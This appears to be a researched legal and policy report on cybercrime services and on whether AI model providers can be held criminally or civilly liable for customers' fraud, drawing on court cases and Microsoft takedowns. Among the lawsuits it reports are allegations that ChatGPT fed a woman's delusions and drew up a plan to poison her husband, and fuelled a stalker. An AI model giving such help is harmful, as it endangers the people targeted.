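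These civil cases rarely get anyone's money back. Tycoon 2FA had an estimated 96,000 victims, and victims linked to RedVDS reported losses of about $40 million in the United States alone. One of the RedVDS victims, a pharmaceutical company in Alabama, joined the suit against RedVDS as a plaintiff, and an association of health organisations joined the one against Tycoon 2FA. A court can award them damages, but collecting from an unnamed person in an unknown country is close to impossible. Most victims aren't parties to the case. A civil court also can't send the operators to prison. Microsoft says its campaigns have led to arrests in Egypt and Nigeria, but those depended on the authorities there.

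Microsoft has also begun to sue several services together. In a case against Amadey, which gives criminals access to computers, and StealC, which steals passwords, it relied on RICO, an American law written for organised crime. *Scaling cybercrime disruption through innovation and AI*, published by Microsoft, explains that its lawyers could treat the two programs as one conspiracy because they used the same infrastructure, despite having different makers. Microsoft disrupted more than 200 of the servers that controlled infected machines. This legal theory suits crimes divided among several suppliers, because it makes the connection between them part of the wrongdoing. It would do little against a company that sold one of those suppliers an ordinary server without knowing what it was for.

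### How well did the court cases work?

Microsoft says that RedVDS lost more than 95 per cent of its infrastructure. That figure measures the operator's losses, and the booter studies are a reason to be cautious about such figures, because attacks recovered in six weeks even though the seized booters lost most of their visitors. Finding out whether fraud fell would require measuring it across all the competing services before and after the shutdown.

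Microsoft's account of the market suggests that customers moved to other services. It says that attackers who lose one tool often shift to alternatives "like Tycoon 2FA", and takes this as a sign that pressure stops any service from remaining dominant. Yet by mid-2025, partway through the eighteen months of pressure it describes, Tycoon 2FA accounted for about 62 per cent of the phishing attempts that Microsoft blocked. When Tycoon 2FA was itself closed, fraudsters still had a supplier, because EvilTokens had been on sale since February 2026.

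The disruption still pushed many operators into closed channels, an effect that a count of domains would miss. Tycoon 2FA's operators would not sell to Microsoft's investigators unless a trusted intermediary vouched for them. A service that has to vet its customers can't easily recruit strangers, and the booters' experience suggests that casual buyers are the ones who give up.

### A supplier that could take back what it sold

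The Fox Tempest case, also from 2026, comes closest to the position of an AI company because Microsoft itself supplied the service that was abused. Software publishers sign their programs with a digital certificate, which lets a computer check who made the program and that nobody has altered it. Fox Tempest used invented identities to open hundreds of Microsoft accounts, obtained real certificates through them, and charged criminals thousands of dollars to make malware look legitimate. Microsoft's *Disrupting Fox Tempest* says the business earned millions.

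Microsoft closed the accounts, revoked the certificates and tightened its checks, but the operators kept adapting. In February 2026 they moved to virtual machines at other companies. Microsoft then obtained a court order, seized the service's website and took hundreds of those machines offline. It reported that the operators were trying to move their customers to another signing service, and that it was working with other signing companies to stop them.

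Criminals can't make a trusted certificate themselves, because computers accept certificates only from issuers they trust. They have to deceive an issuer each time they open a new account. Revoking a certificate can also affect programs already signed with it, so a program that passed as legitimate last week can lose that protection today. Neither constraint applies to domains or rented servers. Only the first applies to merchant accounts, because a shop needs a bank to approve one but keeps the money it has already been paid.

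### Closed models and open-weight models

Closed AI models resemble certificates in that only a few companies run the most capable ones. A criminal can't copy these models, so he has to keep getting accounts from the same few suppliers, and each of them can close his account and look for signs that he has opened another. But a provider can't recall a scam message that its model has already written, and its ban covers only its own customers, whereas the card networks could set rules for thousands of banks. Resold and stolen accounts, like those Storm-2139 used, make bans even less effective.

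The effect of a ban depends on what the service uses the model for. EvilTokens used OpenAI's model for translation, which many models can do. If OpenAI had closed the account in March, the operators could probably have switched to Llama, the open-weight model they were already renting, with little loss of quality. For that kind of work, a closed model is about as easy to replace as a domain name. A service that needed abilities found only in the best closed models would depend on their providers much as the spammers depended on their three banks, until an open-weight model caught up.

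Nobody can withdraw an open-weight model once people have downloaded it, so preventing misuse is up to whoever runs the copies. A small model can run on an ordinary computer without any outside company knowing. Running a large one for a thousand customers takes expensive machines, which most criminal operators would have to rent, as EvilTokens did through Groq. Fewer companies rent out such machines than offer ordinary web hosting, so they may be harder to replace than the hosts that booters and spammers changed so easily. A ban by one of these companies would matter most for a service that needs a large model and has many customers.

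## When does supplying a tool or a server become a crime?

Many of the shutdowns described so far relied on lawful suppliers that cooperated once someone showed them what a customer was doing. Criminal law matters more when a supplier would rather keep the customer. Nearly every legal system punishes people who help with a crime, but countries differ on whether a helper must want the crime to happen or need only know about it. That difference can decide the case against a company that sells the same product to everybody.

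### Sugar and morphine

In the 1930s, distributors around Utica, New York, sold sugar, yeast and tin cans, some of which ended up with the operators of illegal stills. Prosecutors indicted five of the distributors, along with 63 other people, for conspiracy, which is an agreement to commit a crime. At least one distributor had a good idea of what his customer did, because he refused him credit, saying "your business is too risky". An appeal court threw out the five convictions, and the U.S. Supreme Court agreed in *United States v. Falcone* (1940). A supplier who knew that his customer ran a still, but not that the customer was working with others, could not have joined their conspiracy.

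The Court's decision in Falcone was narrow, though lawyers sometimes cite it as if it let sellers ignore what buyers do with their goods. Prosecutors had not charged the distributors with aiding the distilling itself, and the government conceded that no seller had made an agreement with a buyer.

Three years later, in *Direct Sales Co. v. United States* (1943), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the conviction of Direct Sales, a mail-order drug wholesaler that sold morphine to John Tate, a doctor in a South Carolina town of about 2,000 people. An average doctor needed no more than 400 quarter-grain tablets a year. By late 1939 Tate was receiving 5,000 to 6,000 half-grain tablets every month, at least 300 times as much morphine. The federal Bureau of Narcotics had warned the company in 1936 that convicted doctors were buying from it. The country had more than 1,350 drug wholesalers, yet about 27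 per cent of the 204 doctors convicted of drug offences were Direct Sales customers. The company stopped listing lots of 5,000 tablets, as the Bureau asked, but still offered discounts on lots of 500 and 1,000. It once sent Tate a sticker suggesting that he order ahead to use the discounts.

The Court held that a jury could infer from this that the company intended Tate's illegal sales and didn't merely know about them, because it had encouraged his purchases and knew it could profit from them only through his illegal trade. The kind of goods also mattered. Sugar has many lawful uses, so a large order for it proves little, but morphine is restricted, and a huge order from a village doctor has hardly any innocent explanation. A general-purpose AI model is closer to sugar in this respect, while a chatbot advertised for writing phishing emails is closer to morphine. Even if no law restricts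 the chatbot's sale, the advertisement shows what buyers want it for.

Direct Sales also argued that its duty ended when it received a signed official order form. The Court answered that this reasoning would protect even a written agreement to supply a doctor's illegal trade, as long as he filled in the forms. Booter operators make much the same argument when they rely on a notice telling customers to obey the law.

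### Taking part and merely selling

In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Rosemond v. United States* (2014), Justus Rosemond had gone with two others to sell a pound of marijuana. The buyer grabbed the drugs and ran, and one of the sellers fired at him. Witnesses disagreed about who fired, so prosecutors argued that Rosemond was guilty of helping with an armed drug deal even if somebody else had the gun.

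The justices restated the American rule that a helper must do something to further the crime and must intend it to succeed. They added that someone who actively takes part, knowing in advance what the crime involves, has that intent even if he joins reluctantly. The jury had not been told that Rosemond's knowledge had to come in advance, so his case went back to the lower court. The amount of help doesn't matter, and criminals can't escape liability by each doing a different part. A model provider that wanted Mailroom's thefts to succeed could not defend itself by pointing out that it earned only four dollars from the customer who robbed the building firm.

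But Rosemond was in the car. In a footnote, the Court declined to say whether a gun shop owner could be guilty if he sold to a criminal "knowing but not caring" how the gun would be used. Justice Alito wrote separately that some of the Court's earlier decisions seemed to require a helper to act with the purpose of bringing about the crime, while others seemed to require only knowledge.

The U.S. Supreme Court came close to answering the gun-shop question in *Smith & Wesson Brands, Inc. v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* (2025). Mexico had sued seven American gun makers, alleging that they knowingly supplied dealers who sold to drug traffickers. The case was civil, but an American statute blocks most such suits unless the gun maker itself broke a law on selling guns. Mexico therefore had to show that the makers aided the dealers' crimes, and the Court applied the criminal-law test for aiding.

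All nine justices ruled against Mexico. A merchant is not helping buyers commit crimes just because he knows that some of them will misuse his goods, and he usually isn't if he merely fails to police them. Mexico had not identified the dealers it said were breaking the law. The gun makers sold to distributors, who sold to dealers, and the justices saw no reason to think that the makers followed what individual dealers did. The justices also doubted that selling to a known lawbreaker on the same terms as everyone else could ever be enough to make the seller an accomplice. That strongly suggests the gun-shop owner is not guilty, though the Court didn't need to decide the point.

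Just Security's *Artificial Guilt?*, a guide for lawyers to criminal liability for generative AI, compares two prosecutions of companies that show the rule in practice. In the first, the government charged FedEx in 2014 with shipping drugs for online pharmacies that sold them without valid prescriptions. It alleged that drug regulators and Congress had warned FedEx several times, and that the company kept shipping for pharmacies after learning their owners had been arrested. Prosecutors dropped the case four days into the trial. The judge had asked to hear from two federal drug agents who had dealt with FedEx regularly and had never told it to stop.

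Backpage, a classified-advertising site, fared much worse than FedEx. Its staff edited prostitution adverts to remove explicit wording and coached advertisers on getting past its rules. Two of its officers pleaded guilty, and a jury convicted three more. Just Security attributes the different outcomes to how far each company tailored its help to criminals and built its business around them. FedEx delivered a pharmacy's parcels the same way it delivered everyone else's, whereas only people selling sex illegally needed Backpage's editing. But the comparison rests on only two cases, and prosecutors never explained why they dropped the case against FedEx.

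### Choosing not to know

American courts treat wilful blindness, which means deliberately avoiding the facts, as equivalent to knowledge, so a supplier cannot count on staying safe by making sure that nobody tells it anything. The Supreme Court set out the modern test in a patent case, *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011). A company had copied a rival's deep fryer and then asked a lawyer whether its product infringed any patents, without telling him about the copying. The Court held that a person is wilfully blind if he believes there is a high probability that a fact exists and deliberately acts to avoid learning it.

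Both conditions matter for suppliers. Mailroom's host would be wilfully blind if he thought the complaints about a server were probably true and left them unopened so that he could deny having read them. He would not be if he had no particular suspicion and just didn't spend money on monitoring. Similarly, a model provider that decides against an expensive detection system is not wilfully blind, but one that tells staff to stop looking into a suspicious account because of what they might find could be.

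Wilful blindness can substitute only for proof of knowledge. It therefore does little to help convict an ordinary seller if American law doesn't treat him as a helper even when he knows what the buyer is doing. The doctrine is more useful against someone already taking part in a scheme, because a participant's knowledge is enough to show intent, as in Rosemond's case.

### A booter and a bunker

Matthew Gatrel of Illinois ran DownThem, a booter that sold subscriptions, and AmpNode, which supplied servers to people who launched attacks or ran booters of their own. According to Krebs on Security (2022), customers used the services for more than 200,000 attacks, and Gatrel admitted to FBI agents that he ran the services but still went to trial. In September 2021, after nine days, a jury convicted him of attacking computers, conspiring to attack computers and conspiring to commit fraud. He received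 a two-year sentence. *Illinois man sentenced to 2 years in federal prison* (2022) quotes a memorandum in which prosecutors described his business as a "criminal enterprise" that also equipped other criminals to run attack services.

Gatrel's customers chose the targets, but SC Magazine's *DownThem DDoS operator sentenced* reports that he personally advised them on how best to attack particular kinds of target. That removes most of the doubt about intent, because such advice is useless to anyone who isn't attacking something. A notice telling customers to obey the law would do little to outweigh that evidence. Prosecutors don't always charge operators of such services with conspiracy. In December 2022 they charged another booter operator, John Dobbs, with aiding and abetting, which doesn't require proof of an agreement.

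The operators of CyberBunker, a bulletproof host, kept more distance from their customers. They rented out servers in a former military bunker in Traben-Trarbach, in western Germany, and promised to host anything except child abuse material and terrorism-related content. Their customers included large dark-web drug markets. German police raided the bunker in September 2019. Prosecutors charged eight people with forming or joining a criminal organisation and with helping in about 249,000 offences that customers had committed through the servers.

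In December 2021 the regional court in Trier convicted all eight defendants on the organisation charge but not of aiding the customers' offences, because prosecutors had not proved that the defendants knew enough about particular crimes to have intended to help with them. The man who led the business was still sentenced to five years and nine months, nearly three times Gatrel's term. Germany's Federal Court of Justice upheld the convictions in 2023. However, an organisation charge works only against a group that exists to support crime, so it would not apply to an honest host that ignored complaints about one tenant.

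While the trial was still running, the German parliament added section 127 to the criminal code, effective October 2021. It makes it a crime to operate an online trading platform whose purpose is to enable or promote certain crimes. The maximum sentence is five years in prison, or ten if the offender does it as a business. The government's draft had also covered people who knowingly supplied servers for such platforms, but parliament left that part out. The offence therefore fits people who run dark-web markets better than people who host them, such as the bunker's owner.

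### Punishing the supply itself

The CyberBunker case shows how hard it can be to connect a supplier to any one of thousands of crimes. A separate offence of supplying criminal tools avoids that problem.

The main international model is Article 6 of the Council of Europe's Convention on Cybercrime (2001), often called the Budapest Convention. It requires member countries to punish people who make, sell or distribute a program designed or adapted primarily for computer crime, if they intend someone to use it that way. The word "primarily" is there because of dual-use tools, such as programs that find weak points in a network, which serve both attackers and defenders. The drafters thought a ban only on tools made exclusively for crime would be too narrow and too hard to enforce because of the proof required, while a ban on everything open to misuse would catch honest businesses. Article 6 also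 exempts tools made for authorised testing. Countries may opt out of much of the article, but not of the ban on selling passwords and access codes.

Britain went further with the *Police and Justice Act 2006*, which added section 3A to the Computer Misuse Act 1990. Under section 3A, it is an offence to make or supply an "article", which includes any program or electronic data, intending that someone use it in a computer offence such as breaking into an account. It is also an offence to supply an article believing that it is *likely* to be used that way, even without intending it. The maximum sentence for either offence is two years.

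The word "likely" has caused trouble because it could apply to a tool as a whole or to each copy. Suppose that 10,000 people download a network-testing tool and one in a hundred is a criminal. Its author can be nearly certain that somebody will misuse the tool, but each copy has only a 1 per cent chance of going to a criminal. If the law is about the tool as a whole, the author of almost any popular security program is guilty. *Hacking tool guidance finally appears*, a post on the Light Blue Touchpaper blog, reports that the Home Office suggested a 50 per cent test while the bill was going through Parliament, but that the guidance for prosecutors didn't mention it.

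That guidance is now part of the Crown Prosecution Service's *Computer Misuse Act*, which says that a supplier must believe that criminal use is likely and that "mere suspicion is not enough". Prosecutors also consider whether the developer made the tool solely for computer crime, whether it is sold widely through legitimate channels, and whether many people already use it lawfully. A well-known AI model would pass easily. A new, free agent framework would do less well because it is not sold and has few users at first, and readers of the blog made the same complaint about new and free security tools. But the guidance doesn't bind courts, and an author who doesn't believe that his framework is likely to be used in a crime commits no offence under section 3A, however few people use it.

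Under section 7 of the Fraud Act 2006, it is a crime to make or supply an article knowing that it is designed or adapted for fraud, or intending that someone use it for fraud. Believing that fraud is likely isn't enough. The maximum sentence is ten years, compared with two under section 3A. The act's official notes give the example of a device that makes an electricity meter under-record. The two men arrested in London over EvilTokens were suspected of a similar offence, making articles for use in fraud.

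These two sections help answer the earlier question about Mailroom's developer. He built an email-marketing tool for honest shops, so selling it unchanged is not an offence under section 7 unless he intends fraud, even if he guesses what the operator is doing. If the operator asks for a template that copies a bank's sign-in page and he adds it, he has adapted the tool and almost certainly knows it is for fraud. Section 3A might apply sooner, because Mailroom's customers use the stolen passwords to get into accounts, which is a computer offence. That would depend on whether he believed this was the tool's purpose or only suspected the operator.

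Both offences are hard to apply to hosts. An article clearly includes programs and data, but someone who rents out a server hands nothing over. The same problem arises with a model provider, because the customer receives the text the model writes but not the model itself. English law has a broader offence, in the Serious Crime Act 2007, that avoids this problem. A person commits it by doing something that could assist a crime, if he believes that the crime will be committed and that his act will assist it. He has a defence if he acted reasonably.

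### Four suppliers

The table applies these rules to four suppliers. Courts have decided few cases about AI services, so the entries are judgements about how the law would probably apply.

| Supplier | United States | England |
|---|---|---|
| Operator who advertises to criminals | Clearly exposed | Clearly exposed |
| Reseller who asks nothing | Exposed if he builds the business around criminals | Exposed if he believes that criminal use is likely |
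| Model provider warned about a particular account | Unsettled, but the risk is low if it offers no special help | Real risk if it keeps serving the account |
| Model provider that knows only that some customers are criminals | Not exposed | Very unlikely to face charges |

The case against the operator is easy to make because his advertisements show his intent. He seeks out criminals as customers instead of simply offering goods on the open market. In England, prosecutors can charge him for offering to supply the tool, even if it has not yet harmed anyone.

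The reseller might sell access to an AI model to anyone with cryptocurrency and keep no records. If his prices and terms are ordinary and some of his customers are law-abiding, American law treats him much like a sugar merchant. Keeping no records isn't itself a crime, but it is evidence of what he expected, and a jury would weigh it alongside any advertisement on a criminal forum and any extra charge for ignoring complaints. The merchants who supplied MaxiDed with servers ticked boxes to show which kinds of abuse they would allow, and that would count against them. In England, the reseller's login details count as data, so he could be guilty under section 3A if he believed that buyers would probably use them to break into accounts. A reseller who stole the access, as some LLMjacking services do, has committed a crime whatever his customers do.

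The hardest case is a provider that has been warned, and much depends on the warning. Suppose the police tell Mailroom's model provider that a named account is writing phishing messages, and show it some examples. If the provider leaves the account open on its usual terms, an American prosecutor would face the FedEx problem and the doubts the Court expressed in the Mexican case. If its sales staff respond by offering the customer a discount for more use, the case starts to resemble Direct Sales. The warning itself matters more in England, where it could turn the provider's suspicion into a belief that the crimes will continue. A provider that then did nothing would struggle to show that it had acted reasonably.

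A company learns things only through its staff, and under a 1909 Supreme Court decision, American companies are liable for crimes that employees commit in the course of their work and at least partly for the company's benefit. A prosecutor would therefore look for an employee who read the warning, understood it and chose to keep the account open. If the warning went unread in a general inbox, there may be no such employee.

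Just Security suggests that a developer who ignored repeated, credible warnings of specific and serious harm could also face charges for its own recklessness, even if it had not helped anyone else commit a crime. It compares this to the case of a California woman who was convicted over the death of a neighbour killed by her dogs, after about 30 incidents in which the dogs had threatened people or got out of control. Ford, by contrast, was acquitted of reckless homicide over a fire in one of its Pinto cars that killed three people, although prosecutors argued that its executives knew of the defect. Both cases involved deaths, whereas American fraud law requires an intent to defraud, so recklessness would not make the model provider guilty of the theft from the building firm.

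A provider with only general knowledge is in the same legal position as the gun makers. Mailroom's provider is one step further from the crime than they were, because it sells to a developer, who sells to an operator, who sells to the thief. The current policy of American prosecutors supports the same conclusion. In August 2025 a senior Justice Department official, Matthew Galeotti, said that "merely writing code, without ill-intent, is not a crime", and that the department's approach was the same for every technology. He was speaking about cryptocurrency software, and a later administration could take a harder line, but the Supreme Court's decision would still bind it. In England, the literal wording of section 3A leaves some doubt, but a provider whose customers are overwhelmingly honest can truthfully say it doesn't believe any particular customer is likely to commit a crime.

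### Does AI dilute criminal responsibility?

Liu and Xu argue in *The Structural Dilemma of AI-Driven Cybercrime* (2026) that AI weakens criminal responsibility in three ways. First, a program may act long after its developer is no longer involved, which makes cause and effect hard to prove. Second, like Matthias, they think the people behind a system often can't foresee what it will do. Third, the work is spread across model developers, toolmakers, platforms and users, who deal with one another through ordinary sales and may not know what the others intend. The usual charge of helping a criminal tends to fail in such a chain, because it is hard to prove that a developer selling to an unspecified market knew about any one buyer's plans.

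Liu and Xu claim only that prosecutions become less likely to succeed. They argue this without giving figures for prosecutions with and without AI. Their first two points matter most when a program causes a harm that no person intended, a problem that arises with AI agents. They matter little when a customer rents a service in order to steal.

An analysis in Just Security also describes a possible "accountability gap", but suggests that existing law can handle most crime committed with rented AI. Besides the customers, the law reaches people who build or run an AI service for criminals, on the kind of evidence that brought down Backpage. That leaves suppliers who sell a general product, don't shape it for criminals and know of no particular crime. American courts were already letting sugar suppliers in that position go in 1940.

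Liu and Xu are right that a long chain of sellers makes it hard to prove what each seller knew, but AI didn't create this difficulty. AI may make it more common, because a single model provider can now supply part of the work for thousands of services it has never heard of.

Their proposed reforms would give AI developers a duty to foresee misuse, and failure would count as negligence. In some cases, courts would accept proof that a developer significantly raised the risk of harm instead of proof that it caused the harm. A prosecutor could then charge Mailroom's model provider without showing that anyone there knew about Mailroom. But employees could face prison over a crime they neither wanted nor knew about. Fines or compensation could enforce the same duty without imprisoning them.

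## Can victims or regulators hold an AI provider to account for a customer's crime?

Mailroom's model provider is unlikely to be prosecuted, but the building firm could still sue it for the missing $50,000. The firm would need less proof than a prosecutor would. It has to show only that its account is more likely true than not, and proving that the provider was careless can be enough. The provider is also easy to find and able to pay, unlike the customer who took the money.

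### A claim for carelessness

To win a negligence claim, the firm must prove that the provider owed it a duty of care, that the provider breached the duty by being careless, and that the carelessness caused a loss of a kind the law compensates. A fraud victim has trouble proving each of these, especially the duty.

One difficulty is that somebody else committed the crime. Courts generally don't require anyone to protect a stranger from a third person, and the exceptions are narrow. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), a patient told his psychotherapist that he meant to kill a young woman whom the therapist could easily have identified, and later killed her. California's highest court held that a therapist in that position must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim. Mailroom's provider, by contrast, had no dealings with the thief and had never heard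 of the bookkeeper.

The firm's best answer is that the provider's model wrote the message that fooled the bookkeeper, so the provider did more than fail to rescue the firm. People normally have to take care that their own acts don't injure others. The provider would reply that it only ran a machine that did what a customer asked. Much of the litigation over AI depends on this disagreement, because a court will probably find no duty if it sees the provider as a bystander, but might find one if it sees the provider as a participant.

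The other difficulty is that theft by bank transfer usually causes purely financial loss, meaning lost money without any injury or damage to property. American and English courts usually refuse to recognise a duty to avoid causing strangers this kind of loss, because they worry that one careless act could otherwise produce claims without limit. In *Eisenberg v. Wachovia Bank* (2002), a fraudster collected money from his victim through an account he had opened at the bank, and the victim sued the bank for not noticing. A federal appeal court held that the bank owed no duty to someone who was not its customer. A bank knows much more about its account holders than a model provider knows about Mailroom.

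If a court found a duty, it would next ask whether the provider had been careless. American judges sometimes use Judge Learned Hand's formula from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). Under it, a party is careless if B < P × L, where B is the burden of taking a precaution, P is the probability of harm without it, and L is the size of the harm.

Some invented figures show how this might work. Suppose that the provider has 100,000 business accounts, that 100 of them supply services like Mailroom, and that each service's customers steal $500,000 a year. Checking every account by hand costs $50 each, or $5 million in total. The checks catch half of the 100, but most of those operators switch to another model, so closing an account prevents only a fifth of the thefts. The benefit is 50 × $500,000 × 0.2, which is also $5 million, and a jury could decide for either side. But if software can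 pick out the 1,000 most suspicious accounts, and the same 50 are among them, the checks cost $50,000 for the same benefit. A provider that skipped those checks would look careless.

Both the result and causation depend heavily on how easily operators can replace the model. A court asks whether the theft would have happened anyway. EvilTokens could probably have moved its translation work to the open-weight model it already rented, so a victim would struggle to prove that closing EvilTokens' OpenAI account would have protected any particular inbox. Some courts ask instead whether the defendant's conduct was a substantial factor in the harm, which is easier to prove.

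Older courts often held that a deliberate crime broke the causal link between a careless act and the harm that followed. Under the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, the link survives if the risk of that crime is what made the act careless. A security company that leaves a warehouse unlocked, for example, can't escape liability by blaming the burglar. So if a court accepts that a model provider must guard against fraud, the provider can't defend itself by blaming the fraudster. Defendants therefore have a strong reason to dispute that they have such a duty.

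Even a successful claim might not recover much. In many American states, a jury divides the blame in percentages and each defendant pays only its own share. If a jury in such a state put 90 per cent of the blame on the thief and 10 per cent on the provider, the building firm would collect $5,000 from the provider. Some states don't let a careless defendant shift its share onto a deliberate wrongdoer.

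### The suits already in court

Most of the suits testing these questions are about violence, so they avoid the problem of purely financial loss. One was brought by the widow of a man killed in a shooting at Florida State University in April 2025. PBS reports that her suit describes the alleged gunman, a student there, asking ChatGPT when the student union was busiest. According to CyberScoop, the complaint argues that his questions taken together gave reason to fear an attack on the university, and that OpenAI put user engagement and profit ahead of safety.

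An OpenAI spokesman told the Associated Press that ChatGPT had given factual, publicly available answers and had not encouraged anything harmful. That is partly an argument about causation, since a gunman could look up a place's busy hours without a chatbot. In court, the company has argued that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. It has also invoked the First Amendment, a defense that a widow disputes in Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

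Another plaintiff, James Gates of North Carolina, who survived an alleged poisoning by his estranged wife, is suing OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. His complaint, filed in November 2026, lists nine causes of action, according to Hindustan Times' *'She didn't act alone'* (2026). It alleges that ChatGPT fed his wife's delusions about him and then drew up a "personalized plan" for killing him, according to Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot*. If that is right, OpenAI can hardly argue that it only supplied public facts. Chacko's *AI Gone Wrong?* (2026) describes a suit by a woman who says ChatGPT fuelled her former boyfriend's stalking. Fortune (2025) covers a wrongful-death suit against OpenAI and Microsoft over a murder and suicide in Connecticut.

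These plaintiffs have an advantage that the building firm lacks. The person who did the harm talked to the chatbot directly, often at length, and the provider held the conversation on its own machines. If the complaints describe the conversations accurately, a careful reader could have seen the danger. Mailroom's provider, by contrast, received short requests for business emails from a software developer.

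Suits over sexual images are a little closer to fraud cases, because the victim never used the product. A class action filed on 23 January 2026 accuses xAI, the maker of the chatbot Grok, of failing to install safeguards against fake sexual images of real people, according to Bloomberg Government's *Grok Maker xAI Faces Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfake Class Suit* (2026). The plaintiffs claim negligence and defective design. ABA Journal reports the complaint's estimate that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images to X in nine days, of which 41 to 65 per cent (roughly 1.8 to 2.9 million) had sexual content. At that scale a company can't easily say it didn't foresee the misuse, and since Grok itself posted the images on X, xAI had a larger part in the harm than Mailroom's provider had in the theft.

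A victim can also win a lawsuit against a company that has no money left to pay. Lovo, a voice-cloning firm facing a lawsuit, filed for liquidation, and the Miami Herald expects that the suit won't go forward. The largest AI companies can pay almost any fraud claim, but many of the firms that build products on their models can't.

### Helping on purpose: *Taamneh* and *Cox*

The building firm could instead bring a civil claim that the provider aided and abetted the fraud by knowingly helping the thief. Courts in New York and California, for example, generally ask whether the defendant actually knew of the fraud and gave it substantial help. This claim suits financial loss better than negligence does, because the rule against purely financial claims doesn't protect people who knowingly join in a fraud. But the provider must have known more than a negligence claim requires, and two recent Supreme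 Court decisions have made federal aiding-and-abetting claims much harder.

In *Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh* (2023), the family of a man killed in an Islamic State attack on an Istanbul nightclub sued Twitter, Facebook and Google under an anti-terrorism statute that lets American victims claim damages from anyone who aids an attack. The family said the companies had known for years that the group used their platforms to recruit and raise money, had done too little to remove it, and had recommended its posts to users. All nine justices ruled for the companies. Transnational Litigation Blog's *Supreme Court Finds Tech Companies Not Liable for Terrorism* explains that, for liability, the Court required "conscious, voluntary, and culpable participation" in someone else's wrongdoing.

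The justices reasoned that terrorists also use mobile phones and email, and that the algorithms treated the group's posts like everyone else's. The complaint was mainly that the defendants had failed to stop the group, and the Court was wary of imposing liability for inaction. It also required a defendant to have helped with the particular wrong, not merely the organisation behind it. A claimant in the Mailroom case would have to connect the provider to the theft from the building firm. Showing that the provider had been useful to Mailroom in general would not be enough.

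The blog suggests that the decision may matter less for banks, because they know more about their customers than social media companies know about their users. Justice Jackson added that different facts could lead to a different result. A model provider is harder to classify because it may know no more about a customer than Twitter knows about a user, but it supplies newly written text, while Twitter passed on what its users wrote.

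The Court returned to the subject in *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment*, decided on 25 March 2026. Cox sells internet access to about six million subscribers. Record companies hired a firm to trace illegal copying, and over about two years it sent Cox 163,148 notices identifying the connections involved. Under Cox's system of escalating warnings and suspensions, subscribers risked losing their service after 13 notices. Sony pointed out that Cox had cut off only 32 subscribers for copying in that time and hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. Cox answered that its warnings had ended 98 per cent of the copying that the notices identified. A jury awarded Sony and the other companies $1 billion.

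All nine justices sided with Cox. Justice Thomas, writing for seven of them, held that a company offering a service to the public is not liable for copying just because it knows that some customers will use the service to copy. The company must have intended that use, which can be shown only if it encouraged the copying or sold a service tailored to copying and with no other significant use. Under that test, EvilTokens' operators would be liable on both grounds, while the provider of a general model would be liable on neither.

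Justices Sotomayor and Jackson agreed that Cox should win but thought the majority's rule went much too far. They said it would protect a provider even if a customer announced that he needed a new connection because his last provider had cut him off for years of piracy. They would have allowed claims for ordinary aiding and abetting, and would have let courts infer intent where a company is substantially certain of what will follow. Suppose the police have shown Mailroom's provider that an account is sending phishing messages every day, and the provider renews it. A jury might infer intent under the concurring justices' approach but couldn't under the majority's.

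The majority's approach doesn't bind the building firm, though. *Cox* is a copyright case, and the justices were reluctant to add to a statute that has no provision on helpers. Fraud claims mostly come under state law, and state courts decide what that law is. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) reads the decision as possibly closing off aiding-and-abetting claims, but the decision's influence on fraud cases will depend on how persuasive state judges find it. A victim would also stress that the facts differ. Justice Thomas noted that an internet provider can't tell which person in a household or coffee shop copied a song, and can't directly control what people do with their connections, whereas a model provider can read the request, refuse it, or change what the model does for everybody.

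### Is the output somebody else's information?

American internet companies have another defence, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996. Under it, a provider of an online service does not count as the publisher or speaker of information from another "information content provider". If a swindler posts a fake advert on a website, the victim can generally sue the swindler but not the site. The statute defines a content provider as anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information, so a company that helps write a post can lose the protection for it.

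Nobody has settled how this applies to text that a model writes at a customer's request. The provider can argue that the customer supplied the substance, such as the bank to imitate and the excuse to use, and that the model only worded it. The victim can argue that the words deceived her and that the customer wrote none of them. The victim's argument looks stronger on the wording of the statute, since "in part" is easy to satisfy. As GZERO Media recalled, Justice Gorsuch suggested at the 2023 hearing in *Gonzalez v. Google*, the companion case to *Taamneh*, that the protection would not cover chatbots. The Court disposed of the case without ruling on Section 230.

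*The Pipe, Not the Posts* (2026), which Crowell & Moring wrote for its clients, surveys lower-court rulings on when companies keep Section 230 protection. A federal court in California held in 2024 that X kept this protection when it used generative AI to moderate posts. The same court has been less willing to protect companies whose AI rewrites advertisements, and treats whether they contributed enough to lose the protection as a question of fact. An appeal court in Philadelphia went further in 2024 and held that Section 230 did not cover TikTok's recommendations to a child, even though other users had made the videos.

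Two suits against Meta are the closest to Mailroom because the plaintiffs were investors who lost money in a fraud, which used Facebook adverts to push up the price of Chinese penny stocks. *Section 230 Doesn’t Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (Eric Goldman's blog, 2026) explains why the rulings differed. In one suit, the investors alleged that Meta's generative AI had helped to write the adverts, and the court rejected the Section 230 defence. In the other, the investors complained about how Meta's algorithm spread the adverts, and the defence succeeded. The investors in the first suit still lost in June, when the court held that federal securities law displaced their claims, so a victim who overcomes the Section 230 defence can still lose on other grounds.

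That chance may still be useful, because a company that can't get a suit dismissed early may have to hand over its records. A provider's logs would be the best evidence of what it knew about Mailroom. Munger, Tolles & Olson's *Jonathan Blavin and Andrew Nguyen Author Article on Section 230* (2026) notes that courts have become more reluctant to dismiss generative AI suits early under Section 230. In August 2026 a federal appeal court in the western United States ruled that Section 230 is a defence against liability and doesn't spare a company from being sued. Techdirt objects that early dismissal was the point of the law, because even a baseless suit is expensive to fight.

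Courts have been quicker to treat a model's words as the company's own in disputes about false statements. In July 2026 Google failed to end a defamation suit by the activist Robby Starbuck over its AI's statements about him, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026). A regional court in Munich issued a temporary order against Google after its search summaries wrongly linked two publishers to scams. Techdirt reports that the court classed the summaries as Google's own content. Fraud committed with a model's output is a different matter, because Google published its summaries to readers, whereas Mailroom's provider delivered a draft to a software firm, and a thief later chose whom to deceive with it.

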